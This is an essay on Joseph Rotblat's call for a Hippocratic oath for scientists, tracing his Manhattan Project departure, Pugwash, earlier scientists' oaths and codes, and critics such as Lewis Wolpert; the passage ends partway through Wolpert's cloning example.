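# Joseph Rotblat's call for a Hippocratic oath for scientists and the proposals that came before it

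## How did Rotblat come to believe that scientists need an oath?

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish-born British physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, left the project before the bomb was tested, and campaigned against nuclear arms for the rest of his life. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, the meetings of scientists that he had helped to found. In his prize lecture he called for ethical guidelines for scientists, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath" (reprinted in Jewish Currents, *November 4 Joseph Rotblat*). He argued for the idea again in the journal *Science* in 1999.

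The Hippocratic Oath is an ancient Greek text in which a new physician swears to help the sick, to do them no harm and to keep their secrets. It is traditionally credited to Hippocrates, but nobody knows who wrote it. Few doctors now swear the original, which opens with an appeal to Apollo, but many medical schools have their graduates recite a modern version. The oath has no legal force. Courts and licensing bodies discipline doctors under statutes and codes of ethics, the written rules of a profession, which apply whether or not anyone swears to them. The oath adds a personal promise made in public, which gives a doctor a standard to point to when an employer or a government asks for something that would harm a patient.

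Rotblat was 87 when he gave the Nobel lecture. The experiences behind the proposal began in 1939.

### A teacher's answer and an argument for the bomb

Rotblat learned physics in Warsaw under Ludwik Wertenstein, a former assistant of Marie Curie. According to Martin Underwood's biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), Wertenstein taught that scientists are always responsible for the consequences of their work, and Rotblat's belief in an oath came directly from that teaching. It also led him to oppose the idea that science is neutral, meaning that knowledge is neither good nor bad and that ethical questions arise only when someone applies it.

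Early in 1939 Rotblat found by experiment that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split more atoms and release more neutrons. He calculated that this chain reaction could run its course in less than a microsecond, causing an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he felt that scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. That spring he moved to Liverpool to work with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, but in August he went back to Poland, showed Wertenstein his calculations and asked whether he should work on a bomb.

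Rotblat described Wertenstein's answer fifty years later to the historian Martin Sherwin, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the physics. He would not advise Rotblat on the moral question, which he left to Rotblat's own conscience, but said he would not do such work himself.

Underwood probably overstates how directly Rotblat's teacher, Wertenstein, led him to the idea of an oath. In 1939 Rotblat did what Wertenstein had said he himself would not do, and Rotblat told Sherwin that his sense of a scientist's personal responsibility began at Los Alamos, in talks with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

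Rotblat reasoned that German scientists had done much of the work that led to fission, and that some of them might lack his scruples. He thought Hitler would win the war if he alone had the bomb, but could not use it if the Allies had one too and threatened to retaliate. Rotblat concluded that the Allies should build a bomb so that nobody would use one. He hesitated over this argument all summer, then took a plan for bomb research to Chadwick after Germany overran Poland in September.

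Rotblat later decided that his deterrence argument was false. In a 2002 paper on the website of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, he wrote that deterrence might have worked with a rational leader, but that Hitler was not one. He was convinced, though he admitted he could not prove it, that Hitler's last order from the Berlin bunker would have been to drop the bomb on London, knowing what would then happen to Germany. This objection supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew, since a leader with nothing left to lose may ignore a threat that would have restrained him two years earlier. Still, Rotblat had come to believe that he, a scientist with a conscience, had persuaded himself to work on weapons with a bad argument.

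### Leaving Los Alamos

Rotblat came to Los Alamos with Chadwick's British team early in 1944. Los Alamos was the New Mexico laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Rotblat had refused British citizenship because he meant to return to Poland, so General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had to make an exception for him. The scale of the American effort soon persuaded Rotblat that Germany, which was fighting on several fronts, was unlikely to match it. He stayed because he could not rule out that Germany would find a shortcut.

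In March Rotblat was lodging with the Chadwicks, and had what he called a "disagreeable shock" when Groves came to dinner. According to *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat's essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, added to his unease by predicting a nuclear arms race between East and West.

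Rotblat told Sherwin that the decisive news came in October 1944, when Chadwick informed him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat then asked to leave. He had stayed for months after hearing Groves's remark, though popular versions of the story tend to focus on it. He told his obituarist at The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him, but that the news about Germany had made him leave.

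Chadwick passed the request to the laboratory's intelligence chief, who produced a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him for months and seized on his visits to a young woman in Santa Fe, which broke a security rule although Chadwick had approved them. In an unpublished article excerpted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he insisted that the two of them "never talked about the atom bomb project". The agents had dated the supposed conversations, and Rotblat could show that several of the dates were impossible. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom illness had kept in Warsaw in August 1939.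 This was partly true. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and learned only after the war that she had died.

He said nothing in public about his reasons for forty years. He told Sherwin that he had not wanted to discuss this part of his life, and that he wrote the 1985 essay only because the *Bulletin*'s editors asked and one of them, the physicist John Holdren, pressed him.

The story depends heavily on what Rotblat remembered in old age. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train between Washington and New York as he left, and nobody ever found it. No other witness to Groves's remark is on record, and Rotblat worded it differently over the years, as the real purpose in 1985, one purpose in the 1989 interview and the "main purpose" in 2002. Some of his background details are wrong. In 2002 he said the Russians were still holding the Germans at Stalingrad in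 March 1944, more than a year after that battle ended. He told Sherwin that he had reached Los Alamos in January, but Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, cited Groves's appointment book, which places Rotblat in Washington on 25 February.

The same records show that Groves did visit Los Alamos twice that March, which gives Rotblat's account some support. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, finds the remark plausible, if a little "too perfect". The October date is harder to confirm. Sherwin objected that the Allied mission investigating the German programme had no direct evidence until later in the year. Rotblat stood by his date and said that Chadwick often heard intelligence early.

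Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown poses a bigger challenge to his account. According to Wellerstein, Brown argues that Rotblat was partly pushed out. French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a known Communist. This led to a quarrel between Washington and London, which gave Chadwick a motive to remove non-British citizens from his team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Wellerstein dates the quarrel to December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, the pressure came after his decision and at most made it easier for him to leave, but the October date comes from Rotblat himself. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025), Brown calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" Rotblat gave in his 1985 essay, "but no less noble". The essay did carry a warning that it left out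 personal matters that might be important.

### Was he the only one?

Obituaries usually say that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons, as Pomper's *In Memoriam* did in 2005. Holdren's *Retrospective* more carefully says that he was the only one to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Other physicists had refused to work on the bomb from the start, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*. Others objected but stayed, including James Franck, Leo Szilard and several colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory, who sent the government a report in June 1945 opposing a surprise attack on Japan.

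No other departure of this kind from Los Alamos has come to light, and Holdren's version of the claim is fair. But it is almost impossible to prove, because security officers ordered Rotblat to hide his reasons and would presumably have ordered anyone else to do the same.

Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born physicist and a friend of Rotblat's, was among those who kept working on the bomb. In a 1989 lecture, excerpted in CERN Courier's *Responsibility of scientists* (2003), he said "with a certain feeling of shame" that he did not think of stopping when Germany surrendered in May 1945, with the bomb about three months from completion. He and his colleagues told themselves that the bomb would save lives in the war with Japan, which he called a rationalisation. They were also drawn to the problem itself, after years of working almost day and night. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*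 (Byers, 2002) reports that Richard Feynman similarly said late in life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

This agrees closely with what Rotblat had written in 1985 about the people who stayed. Scientific curiosity was the reason he heard most often, and the war with Japan was another. Some colleagues agreed with him that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide. That judgement is harsh, and Rotblat had an advantage over most of them, since Chadwick had told him about Germany months before the news was widely known. But the work continued even after everyone at Los Alamos knew, by May 1945, that Germany was beaten.

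### The Manifesto and Pugwash

After Hiroshima, Rotblat gradually moved into medical physics, where he could be surer that his work would do some good. Brown points out that for some years he went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's atomic programme. He also tried to organise a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons, a proposal that Underwood says his Liverpool colleagues received warmly. The harshest opposition came from left-wing physicists, among them Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell, who objected that a halt would leave the United States with a monopoly.

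The hydrogen bomb made Rotblat a public figure. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini Atoll showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. Rotblat analysed the dust and worked out that most of the explosive energy had come from splitting uranium, which meant the weapon produced far more radioactive fallout than the public knew. By then he had met the philosopher Bertrand Russell on a BBC programme about the bomb, and Russell came to rely on him for technical advice. Russell drafted a statement on nuclear war, which Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death. Rotblat chaired the launch of the statement, known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories wrote "as human beings, members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". They urged governments to admit that a world war could no longer serve their purposes, and they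 asked scientists to meet and assess the danger.

That meeting took place two years later, in July 1957. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, offered to pay for it if the scientists came to his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and 22 people from ten countries did, including Americans and Soviets. Rotblat ran the organisation that grew out of it for about its first fifteen years. Its participants met in private, could talk across the Cold War divide as fellow scientists, and took their conclusions home to officials in person.

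This makes its influence hard to measure. Jack Harris, in his chapter of the memorial volume *Joseph Rotblat* (2007), edited by Braun, Hinde and colleagues, observes that governments prefer to take the credit for wise decisions. He cites Lord Zuckerman, for many years the British government's chief scientific adviser, who said in 1990 that pressure from Pugwash had played an important part in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Harris also credits Soviet participants with winning their government's support for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Sejersted, the Nobel Committee's chairman, was more guarded, saying in *Award ceremony speech* only that Pugwash "probably played a not insignificant part" in such agreements.

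### From one refusal to a shared rule

Rotblat's departure did not slow the bomb. The first test took place less than seven months after he sailed, and the colleagues he might have persuaded believed he had gone home because of his wife. His record suggests that these years taught him how little a private refusal changes and that a profession needs a norm its members share, though he is not quoted here as saying so. His 1985 essay supports this inference. Colleagues who agreed with him stayed because they would not take "an individual stand", and a public promise made by many scientists would have made such a stand easier. He also doubted his own conscience, writing that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

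Rotblat came closest to stating the point in a message for a commemoration at Los Alamos in July 2005, a few weeks before he died. He quoted an appeal by Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division during the war. Bethe had called on individual scientists everywhere to stop work on new nuclear weapons, and argued that they could still influence events by "withholding their skills", that is, refusing work that could not go ahead without them. Rotblat wanted the scientific community as a whole to endorse that call.

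## Who had proposed an oath or a code for scientists before Rotblat?

Dozens of others had proposed a Hippocratic oath for scientists before Rotblat, though people often credit him with the idea. The fullest list comes from Guillermo Lemarchand, a UNESCO science-policy consultant who helped write one of the oaths. Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, counted about 90 oaths, pledges and codes. By his count, about 70 of them already existed in 1999, when Rotblat argued for an oath at the World Conference on Science in Budapest, and several universities were using one.

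The earliest oath for scientists on Lemarchand's list is fictional. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627), the scientists of an imaginary island decide together which discoveries to publish and swear to keep the rest secret, in some cases even from the state. In 1917 a British association of scientific workers tried to promote an oath, then dropped it as impractical. The chemist Frederick Soddy was one of the first to see that atoms might hold enough energy for a weapon. Between the world wars he argued that scientists shared responsibility for how society used their discoveries, though Lemarchand lists no oath by him.

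The idea became more urgent after Hiroshima. The playwright Bertolt Brecht was revising his *Life of Galileo* when he heard about the bombing, and he rewrote the ending. His Galileo, who has recanted under pressure from the Church, now believes that if he had held firm, scientists might have developed something like the doctors' oath and promised to use their knowledge only for humanity's benefit. Instead, he expects a breed of inventive dwarfs who will hire themselves out for any purpose. In September 1945 the American anthropologist Gene Weltfish published a one-sentence pledge in *Scientific Monthly* for scientists to use their knowledge "for the good of humanity" and work with colleagues of every nation. The novelist Aldous Huxley reprinted it the following year.

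Many of the people who built the bomb could have signed Weltfish's pledge with a clear conscience, because they believed the bomb would save lives. A useful oath would have to give scientists more guidance than hers did.

### Popper's oath for students

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more careful proposal in 1968, during a session on science and ethics at the International Congress of Philosophy in Vienna. He published the talk as *The moral responsibility of the scientist* (1971), and it became a chapter of his collection *The myth of the framework* (1996). Popper was best known for arguing that scientists make progress by finding errors in their theories, which they can never prove true.

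Popper began with the ancient oath, which he divided into three parts. First, the apprentice acknowledges a deep obligation to his teacher, whom he promises to treat like a father. (Popper thought the teacher had an obligation to the apprentice too.) Second, the apprentice promises to keep up the high standards of the art and to pass them on to his own apprentices. Third, he promises to use his skill to relieve suffering, to avoid doing harm and to keep his patients' secrets.

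Popper also pointed out that the Hippocratic oath was an apprentice's oath, which students in antiquity swore when they began their training rather than at graduation, so he wrote his own version for students. In science, an oath taken this early can still influence which field a student chooses, a decision graduates have often already made.

According to Lemarchand's summary, Popper's student would undertake the following, in this order:

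1. To help knowledge grow by searching for the truth, while remembering that everyone is fallible and that even the greatest minds have made mistakes.
2. To respect the tradition and the community that he or she is joining, and to be loyal to the teachers who have shared their knowledge, without ceasing to criticise colleagues or himself or herself, and without intellectual arrogance.
3. To put loyalty to humanity above every other loyalty. Any research may affect other people's lives, so the student must try to foresee how someone could misuse it and warn against this.

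The ancient oath begins with duties to the teacher, but Popper put these second, after the search for truth. He probably did so because he thought science advances by correcting errors, and students who put loyalty to their teachers first would hesitate to point out their teachers' mistakes. The search for truth also defines a scientist's job as treating patients defines a doctor's. Popper did not list the duties in order of importance, however, since loyalty to humanity comes last and overrides the rest.

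Popper asked scientists to foresee the unintended consequences of their work as far as they could, and to draw attention to those that society should avoid. A scientist who looked hard and still missed something would have kept the oath. The duty was therefore consistent with his long-standing argument that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because if we could predict tomorrow's discoveries, we would already have made them.

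Popper's oath leaves the person who swears it to decide the hardest question, whether a physicist should work on a bomb. In another chapter of the same book, dating from the early 1960s, Popper argued that nuclear weapons were dangerous but had probably postponed a nuclear war. He thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what could happen when only one side had the bomb. A similar argument led Rotblat into bomb research in 1939, but he later rejected it. Popper and the older Rotblat could both have sworn loyalty to humanity in good faith and still disagreed on this question.

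### The Uppsala Code

A group at Uppsala University in Sweden took a firmer position on weapons. The physicist Eric Fawcett reports in *The ethics of science and scholarship* (1994) that its members met from 1981 to 1984 to discuss the ethical problems of research, and that they came from the natural and social sciences, medicine, technology, law and theology. Four of them, Bengt Gustafsson, Lars Rydén, Gunnar Tibell and Peter Wallensteen, published the resulting code in the *Journal of Peace Research* under the heading *Focus On* (1984).

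They wrote the code because they worried about how others applied research, above all in war. They doubted that scientists could defend "any support to weapons development", because modern weapons were so dangerous. They addressed the code to individual scientists, who would judge the consequences of their own work. They admitted that this was always difficult and sometimes impossible, since scientists rarely control how others use their results and often do not plan their own projects. They thought scientists should sincerely try anyway.

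The code has four numbered rules, which Lemarchand reprints in full:

1. Scientists should steer their research so that neither its applications nor its other consequences do significant ecological damage.
2. Research should not make it harder for people now or in the future to live securely. Scientists should therefore not aim at applications or skills for war or oppression, and the consequences of their work should not conflict with the human rights recognised in international agreements.
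3. Scientists have a special responsibility to assess the consequences of their research carefully and to make them public.
4. Scientists who conclude that their research conflicts with the code should stop it and state their reasons publicly. In reaching that conclusion they should consider both how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

The code ends with an appeal to other scientists to support colleagues who have to give up their research for these reasons.

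The rule against military applications would have barred a physicist from working at Los Alamos at all, because it has no exception for self-defence or for deterring an enemy who may be building the same weapon. The instruction to weigh likelihood against seriousness is slightly less strict. In 1943 the physicist might have argued that a German bomb was the greater danger and that the Allies had to be ready for it. After learning in late 1944, as Rotblat did, that Germany was not building a bomb, the physicist could no longer have argued this and would have had to stop.

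Besides stopping work, the physicist must tell the public what the bomb could do and explain why he or she is leaving. At Los Alamos, that would have meant revealing one of the most closely guarded secrets of the war and very likely going to prison. Rotblat left but kept his reasons secret, so he did only half of what the code would have required.

The example shows two weaknesses in the code. Read strictly, the ban on military applications would have kept physicists out of radar research, which helped Britain defend itself against bombers in 1940. The duty to speak publicly is also hardest to carry out in secret weapons work, where it matters most. The International Society for Social Responsibility, a group of scientists meeting in Trondheim, Norway, had recognized this second problem in 1971 and wanted employment contracts to let scientists disclose their results when their pledge required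 it. This would address the problem in principle, but it is hard to imagine a weapons laboratory agreeing to it.

The Uppsala text is a code with no ceremony attached. *Formulating International Ethical Guidelines for Science (ICSU-SCRES)*, a paper from the ethics committee of the International Council for Science, records a worry that oaths make ethics seem optional, because an oath concerns only those who take it. The Uppsala group avoided this problem in principle by addressing every scientist, but it could not enforce the code, so in practice the code also depended on scientists choosing to follow it.

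### Oaths from London and Buenos Aires

Other people in the same years wanted a short text that scientists could sign or recite. Meredith Thring, a British engineering professor, was among the most persistent. The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath* dates his first proposal to 1971, but Lemarchand gives the text of an oath for engineers that Thring presented in Bratislava in 1969. Engineers who took it would promise to work only on projects that they believed, after conscientious examination, would help people live together in peace and dignity. They would also promise to try to reduce noise, pollution and damage to wildlife.

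Thring later wrote a shorter oath for scientists, engineers and executives, which the Institute for Social Inventions in London began to circulate in 1987. Its first 19 signatories included the Nobel laureates John Kendrew, Abdus Salam and Maurice Wilkins. They promised to respect the well-being of humanity, the earth and all its species, and not to let nationality, politics, prejudice or material advancement come between their work and their duty to present and future generations. Much of the wording follows the Declaration of Geneva, the modern doctors' oath from 1948. Thring told The Scientist that "no one wants pointless restrictions", and his oath contains no specific restrictions and does not mention weapons.

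The Buenos Aires oath came out of a week-long symposium on scientists, peace and disarmament in April 1988. Physics students aged 19 to 23 organised it with the University of Buenos Aires, a few years after Argentina's return to democracy, and more than 500 people attended each day. Lemarchand helped organise the symposium and sat on the drafting committee with Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists. He recalls that none of the drafters knew the text of any earlier oath.

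The committee soon split. Some members wanted graduates to refuse any military-funded work. Others feared that this would divide scientists and lead to discrimination among them. The committee settled on a text that appeals to individual conscience. New graduates swear that their research will be for the benefit of humanity and for peace, and that they will never use their abilities to injure human dignity. They promise to rely on their own convictions and on real knowledge of the situation and the possible consequences of their work. They also promise not to put pay or prestige first or submit to the interests of employers or politicians. If they break the promise, they answer only to their conscience.

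The drafters also wrote an English version for established scientists to sign, and a dozen Nobel laureates did so within months. Victor Weisskopf, Rotblat's friend from Los Alamos, also signed. On his copy he seems to have added "as far as I can" after the promise to work in the interest of society and peace.

Institutions were more cautious than individuals. In August 1988 the Argentine delegation asked the International Astronomical Union to invite universities to consider a voluntary oath of this kind. The union's general secretary urged the delegation to withdraw the motion, saying the subject was arguably outside the union's business and might produce a split vote. Four years earlier, physics students at Berkeley had voted overwhelmingly for a voluntary graduation pledge against military work. Their department head annulled the vote and said some parents were annoyed.

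The governing council of the University of Buenos Aires approved its oath in March 1989 as one of several that science graduates could choose at their degree ceremony. Lemarchand reports that 70 to 80 per cent of them have chosen it since. This is impressive for a voluntary oath, but Lemarchand helped write it and does not explain how he arrived at the figure. In his account, nobody followed the graduates into their careers to see whether those who swore the oath turned down more military work than those who did not.

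### Counting the proposals

Lemarchand also used his list to study how the idea had spread. He added up the proposals year by year and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that biologists use for populations and economists for new technologies. It has the form

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where N(t) is the number of proposals made by time t, K is the ceiling that the total approaches, r sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the midpoint. New proposals arrive fastest at the midpoint, when half of the eventual total exists. Lemarchand's midpoint fell in mid-1987, a year with eight new proposals. The world's stock of nuclear warheads had peaked at 70,586 in 1986, and military spending peaked in the same year.

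The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But a running total can never fall, so a smooth rising curve will often fit it well. The list is also uneven. It includes the original Hippocratic Oath, a seventeenth-century oath for pharmacists, several calls for an oath that offered no text, and a 1954 pledge of loyalty to the United States whose author hoped it would end such proposals. Some texts appear more than once. The Student Pugwash pledge is listed under both 1995 and 1999, when Rotblat endorsed it, and the Argentine physicists' oath of 2000 is largely a Spanish translation of it.

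Lemarchand writes that publicity for the Buenos Aires oath brought him news of similar efforts around the world. He was therefore more likely to hear about oaths from 1987 and 1988 than about oaths from, say, 1962, and this alone could produce a peak near the year of his symposium.

Even if the peak is real, its date does not show that the warheads caused the proposals. Tension between the superpowers in the early 1980s could have driven both. Nobody in 1986 knew that the stockpile had reached its maximum, so people could not have been responding to the peak itself. The number of warheads also fell by about two thirds between 1986 and 2009, yet 34 of the 90 entries date from 1988 or later, including several on biology and one on software.

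The texts themselves are better evidence of a link, because many of the people who wrote them said the arms race had moved them to write. The Uppsala group named nuclear war among the great problems facing humanity. In 1985 John Kogut and other American scientists and engineers pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, because they thought it would speed up the arms race.

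### Did any of them influence Rotblat?

Rotblat did not necessarily learn from the earlier proposals. The text he is known to have endorsed by name is the Student Pugwash pledge, and he is not known to have credited Popper or the Uppsala group. Popper's proposal is the most developed of the early ones, but the only evidence that it influenced Rotblat is its date and subject.

The evidence is much stronger for the oaths that came through Pugwash. At the 1967 Pugwash conference in Ronneby, Sweden, a year before Popper's talk, the physicist Harald Wergeland proposed an oath in which scientists would promise not to use their training for any purpose they knew was "intended to harm human beings". Rotblat was running Pugwash at the time and edited the proceedings, which contain Wergeland's paper. A Pugwash working group took up a similar text at Oxford in 1972, and two years later the physicist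 Philip Smith introduced it into graduation ceremonies at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. In 1982 Rotblat edited a book on scientists and disarmament with a chapter describing a graduation oath at the University of Zagreb.

Rotblat had almost certainly known of such oaths for two decades before he showed much interest in them. According to Lemarchand, Rotblat first said at the 1988 Pugwash conference that the idea might be worth considering. He then convened a working group on it for the 1990 conference at Egham, near London. Thring, Rydén and Lemarchand, who had helped produce the London, Uppsala and Buenos Aires texts, all attended. The astronomer Martin Rees drafted the group's report, which suggested the London and Buenos Aires oaths as models. Lemarchand had an interest in telling the story this way, since the Buenos Aires oath was partly his.

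In 1999, Rotblat instead chose the Student Pugwash pledge. Its signers promise not to use their education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or ...", which is very close to Wergeland's 1967 wording. The students who wrote it may have taken the phrase from the older Pugwash oath, although Lemarchand does not say where they found it.

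## What did Rotblat ask for in 1995 and 1999, and how did critics answer?

Rotblat mentioned the oath in a single tentative sentence of his Nobel lecture, delivered in Oslo on 10 December 1995. In the lecture, *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (Rotblat, 1995), he asked the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, his fellow scientists to remember their responsibility to humanity, and citizens everywhere to help abolish war. The oath comes near the end of the appeal to scientists.

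He began that appeal by asking whether any scientist should work on weapons of mass destruction. Hans Bethe had recently answered with a clear "no", and Rotblat read out in full the statement Bethe had issued for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. In it, Bethe, then 88, expressed relief that nobody had used nuclear weapons since the war, and horror that there were a hundred times more of them than anyone at Los Alamos had imagined. He called on scientists everywhere to withhold their skills from work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Rotblat added that if every scientist complied, the arms race would be over.

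He then said that scientists had a duty to expose the real purpose of research when governments or companies concealed it, and that whistle-blowing should become part of their ethos. He admitted that whistle-blowers could suffer severely and gave the example of Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician serving 18 years in prison for revealing that his country was secretly making plutonium for nuclear weapons.

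Rotblat raised the oath only after this, saying that the time had come for ethical guidelines, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary Hippocratic Oath". He thought an oath would be most valuable to young scientists starting their careers, and he was pleased that the US Student Pugwash group had taken up the idea. He proposed no wording. The oath was by far the mildest of his requests, since Bethe wanted scientists to refuse a whole class of work and a whistle-blower might go to prison.

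### The argument of 1999

Rotblat kept pressing the idea. Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* describes a meeting at the Royal Society in December 1997 at which he called for an oath from the floor, along with an international panel on ethics. In June 1999 he made the case to the World Conference on Science in Budapest. Scientists and administrators from around the world contacted him after that speech, according to Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999). His essay in *Science* came out on 19 November, and a longer one followed in December, Rotblat (1999), in *The social conscience of scientists*. His argument in the longer essay has four steps:

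1. Decades used to pass between a discovery and its first application, and different people, mostly engineers, did the applying. Now applications can follow at once, and the scientists who made the discovery may pursue them.
2. Scientists therefore cannot excuse themselves by saying that science is neutral. Rotblat called this attitude immoral, "because it eschews personal responsibility for the likely consequences of one's actions".
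3. A patient's life is in the doctor's hands, which is why doctors take an oath. Scientists now have a "somewhat similar role in relation to humanity".
4. Scientists should therefore make a similar promise when they receive their degrees.

Rotblat overstated how far pure and applied science had merged, since plenty of astronomers and mathematicians still do work with no foreseeable application. But he needed only the weaker claim that many researchers can predict roughly how others will use their results.

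The comparison with doctors is weaker. A doctor usually treats one patient at a time, and the patient can say what they want. People disagree about what would keep humanity safe, most obviously over nuclear deterrence, and hardly any scientist controls humanity's fate alone.

Rotblat borrowed from Michael Atiyah, a mathematician who was then president of Pugwash, to explain why scientists owe society more than other citizens do. Atiyah thought people should care about the consequences of making discoveries, just as they should care about the consequences of having children. He also argued that scientists understand technical problems better than politicians, can help to solve them, can warn of future dangers, and belong to an international community that can take a global view. These are mostly reasons for scientists to inform and advise the public, which Rotblat's critics agreed they should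 do. They are much weaker reasons for a scientist to refuse a job.

Rotblat also appealed to scientists' self-interest. If they lost the public's trust, governments could cut off research money or impose harmful regulations, so he thought it far better for scientists to regulate themselves.

In another article that year, *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century*, Rotblat (1999) went considerably further. He believed that the natural sciences had advanced faster than the social sciences, so people had learned how to destroy themselves before they had learned how to live without war. Ideally the social sciences would catch up, but that might take a long time, so meanwhile he wanted to slow some areas of natural science, for example by imposing ethical codes. He recognized that this brought to mind regimes that had tried to control what people thought, but he still put preventing catastrophe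 ahead of complete freedom of research.

### The Student Pugwash pledge

In 1999 Rotblat recommended an oath for science graduates that American students already had, instead of writing his own. Jack Boag, of the Institute of Cancer Research in London, had pointed out the American oath at the 1997 meeting.

The four-sentence pledge opens with a promise almost anyone could agree to, "to work for a better world" in which people use science and technology responsibly.

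In the pledge's only prohibition, signers promise never to put what they have learned to a use that is "intended to harm human beings or the environment". Rotblat wrote that nobody could take the pledge and also have a career related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the wording does not settle the matter. A physicist who believes in deterrence builds warheads so that nobody will use them, and can honestly claim to intend no harm. Rotblat had reasoned this way in 1939, and could have signed the pledge before starting work on the bomb.

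Rotblat mentioned only weapons of mass destruction, but his pledge can also be read to rule out much more, because armies also use rifles and artillery shells to harm people. The biologist Lewis Wolpert, his most direct critic, took it to mean that no scientist should ever work for the army or the defence industry.

Signers then promise that throughout their careers they will "consider the ethical implications" of their work before they act. This commits them to thinking about the ethics of their work, but not to any particular conclusion. In the last sentence, they accept that the demands on them may be great and say they are signing because individual responsibility is "the first step on the path to peace".

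The pledge doesn't mention whistle-blowing, which Rotblat had wanted to make part of every scientist's ethos. A signer who discovered an employer's secret weapons work could keep the pledge by resigning and saying nothing, whereas the Uppsala code would have required a public explanation. In his 2003 speech *Science and Human Values*, Rotblat quoted stronger wording from the European Physical Society's oath, whose takers promise to try to stop any use of their work that they consider detrimental to the human race. He still considered the students' version suitable for graduation.

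### Courses, academies and review committees

Rotblat called university courses on the ethics of science a precondition for the pledge. He also wanted every national academy of sciences to state explicitly that ethical issues are an integral part of scientists' work, because he thought senior scientists needed reminding as much as new graduates did.

The academies would then set up ethical committees, an idea Rotblat took from hospitals, where such a committee must approve any research project involving patients. The committees, made up of eminent scientists from several disciplines, would examine proposed projects for harmful long-term effects, starting with genetic engineering. They would do this while other reviewers judged scientific merit and cost, and they would apply the same criteria in every country. In 2003 he suggested that the International Council for Science could coordinate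 the work.

These committees could have affected far more research than the pledge, since they would have reviewed projects whether or not the scientists had taken it. They would also have had a harder job than the hospital committees they were modeled on, because they would have had to judge what other people might do with a result many years later rather than the risks of a planned trial to its patients.

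He expected much less from the pledge itself. Times Higher Education reported that he acknowledged it would hardly be binding. He wrote that it would at least have "an important symbolic value" and might also make young scientists more aware of the wider issues and encourage them to think hard before taking up research that could do harm.

### Wolpert's objections

Wolpert, who studied how embryos develop at University College London, answered the *Science* essay in an article for the Nobel Prize website. He called the pledge's aims noble but thought the pledge raised severe difficulties for science.

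He argued that reliable scientific knowledge is morally neutral, and that ethical questions arise only when someone uses it to make a product, such as genetically modified food. If genes determine some of our behaviour, he argued, that is just how the world is. Rotblat replied that research and application had become too close for researchers to deny responsibility for the results.

Wolpert and Rotblat were partly talking about different things. Wolpert is right that the number of neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits is neither good nor bad. But a physicist who measures that number for a weapons laboratory has made a choice that other people can judge. Since the pledge covers only what signers do with their education, a scientist could accept Wolpert's whole view of knowledge and still sign. Rotblat instead argued against the idea of neutrality itself, which was a harder case to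 win and was not necessary to defend the pledge.

Wolpert also argued that nobody can predict what scientists will discover or how others will apply it, and gave cloning as an example. In the 1960s biologists wanted to know whether an embryo's cells lose some of their genes, or permanently switch them off, as the embryo develops. They replaced the nuclei of frog eggs with nuclei from the cells of older embryos and adult frogs. Some of the eggs developed, so the genes still worked. The resulting frogs were clones of the animals that had supplied the nuclei, but this was incidental to the experiment.

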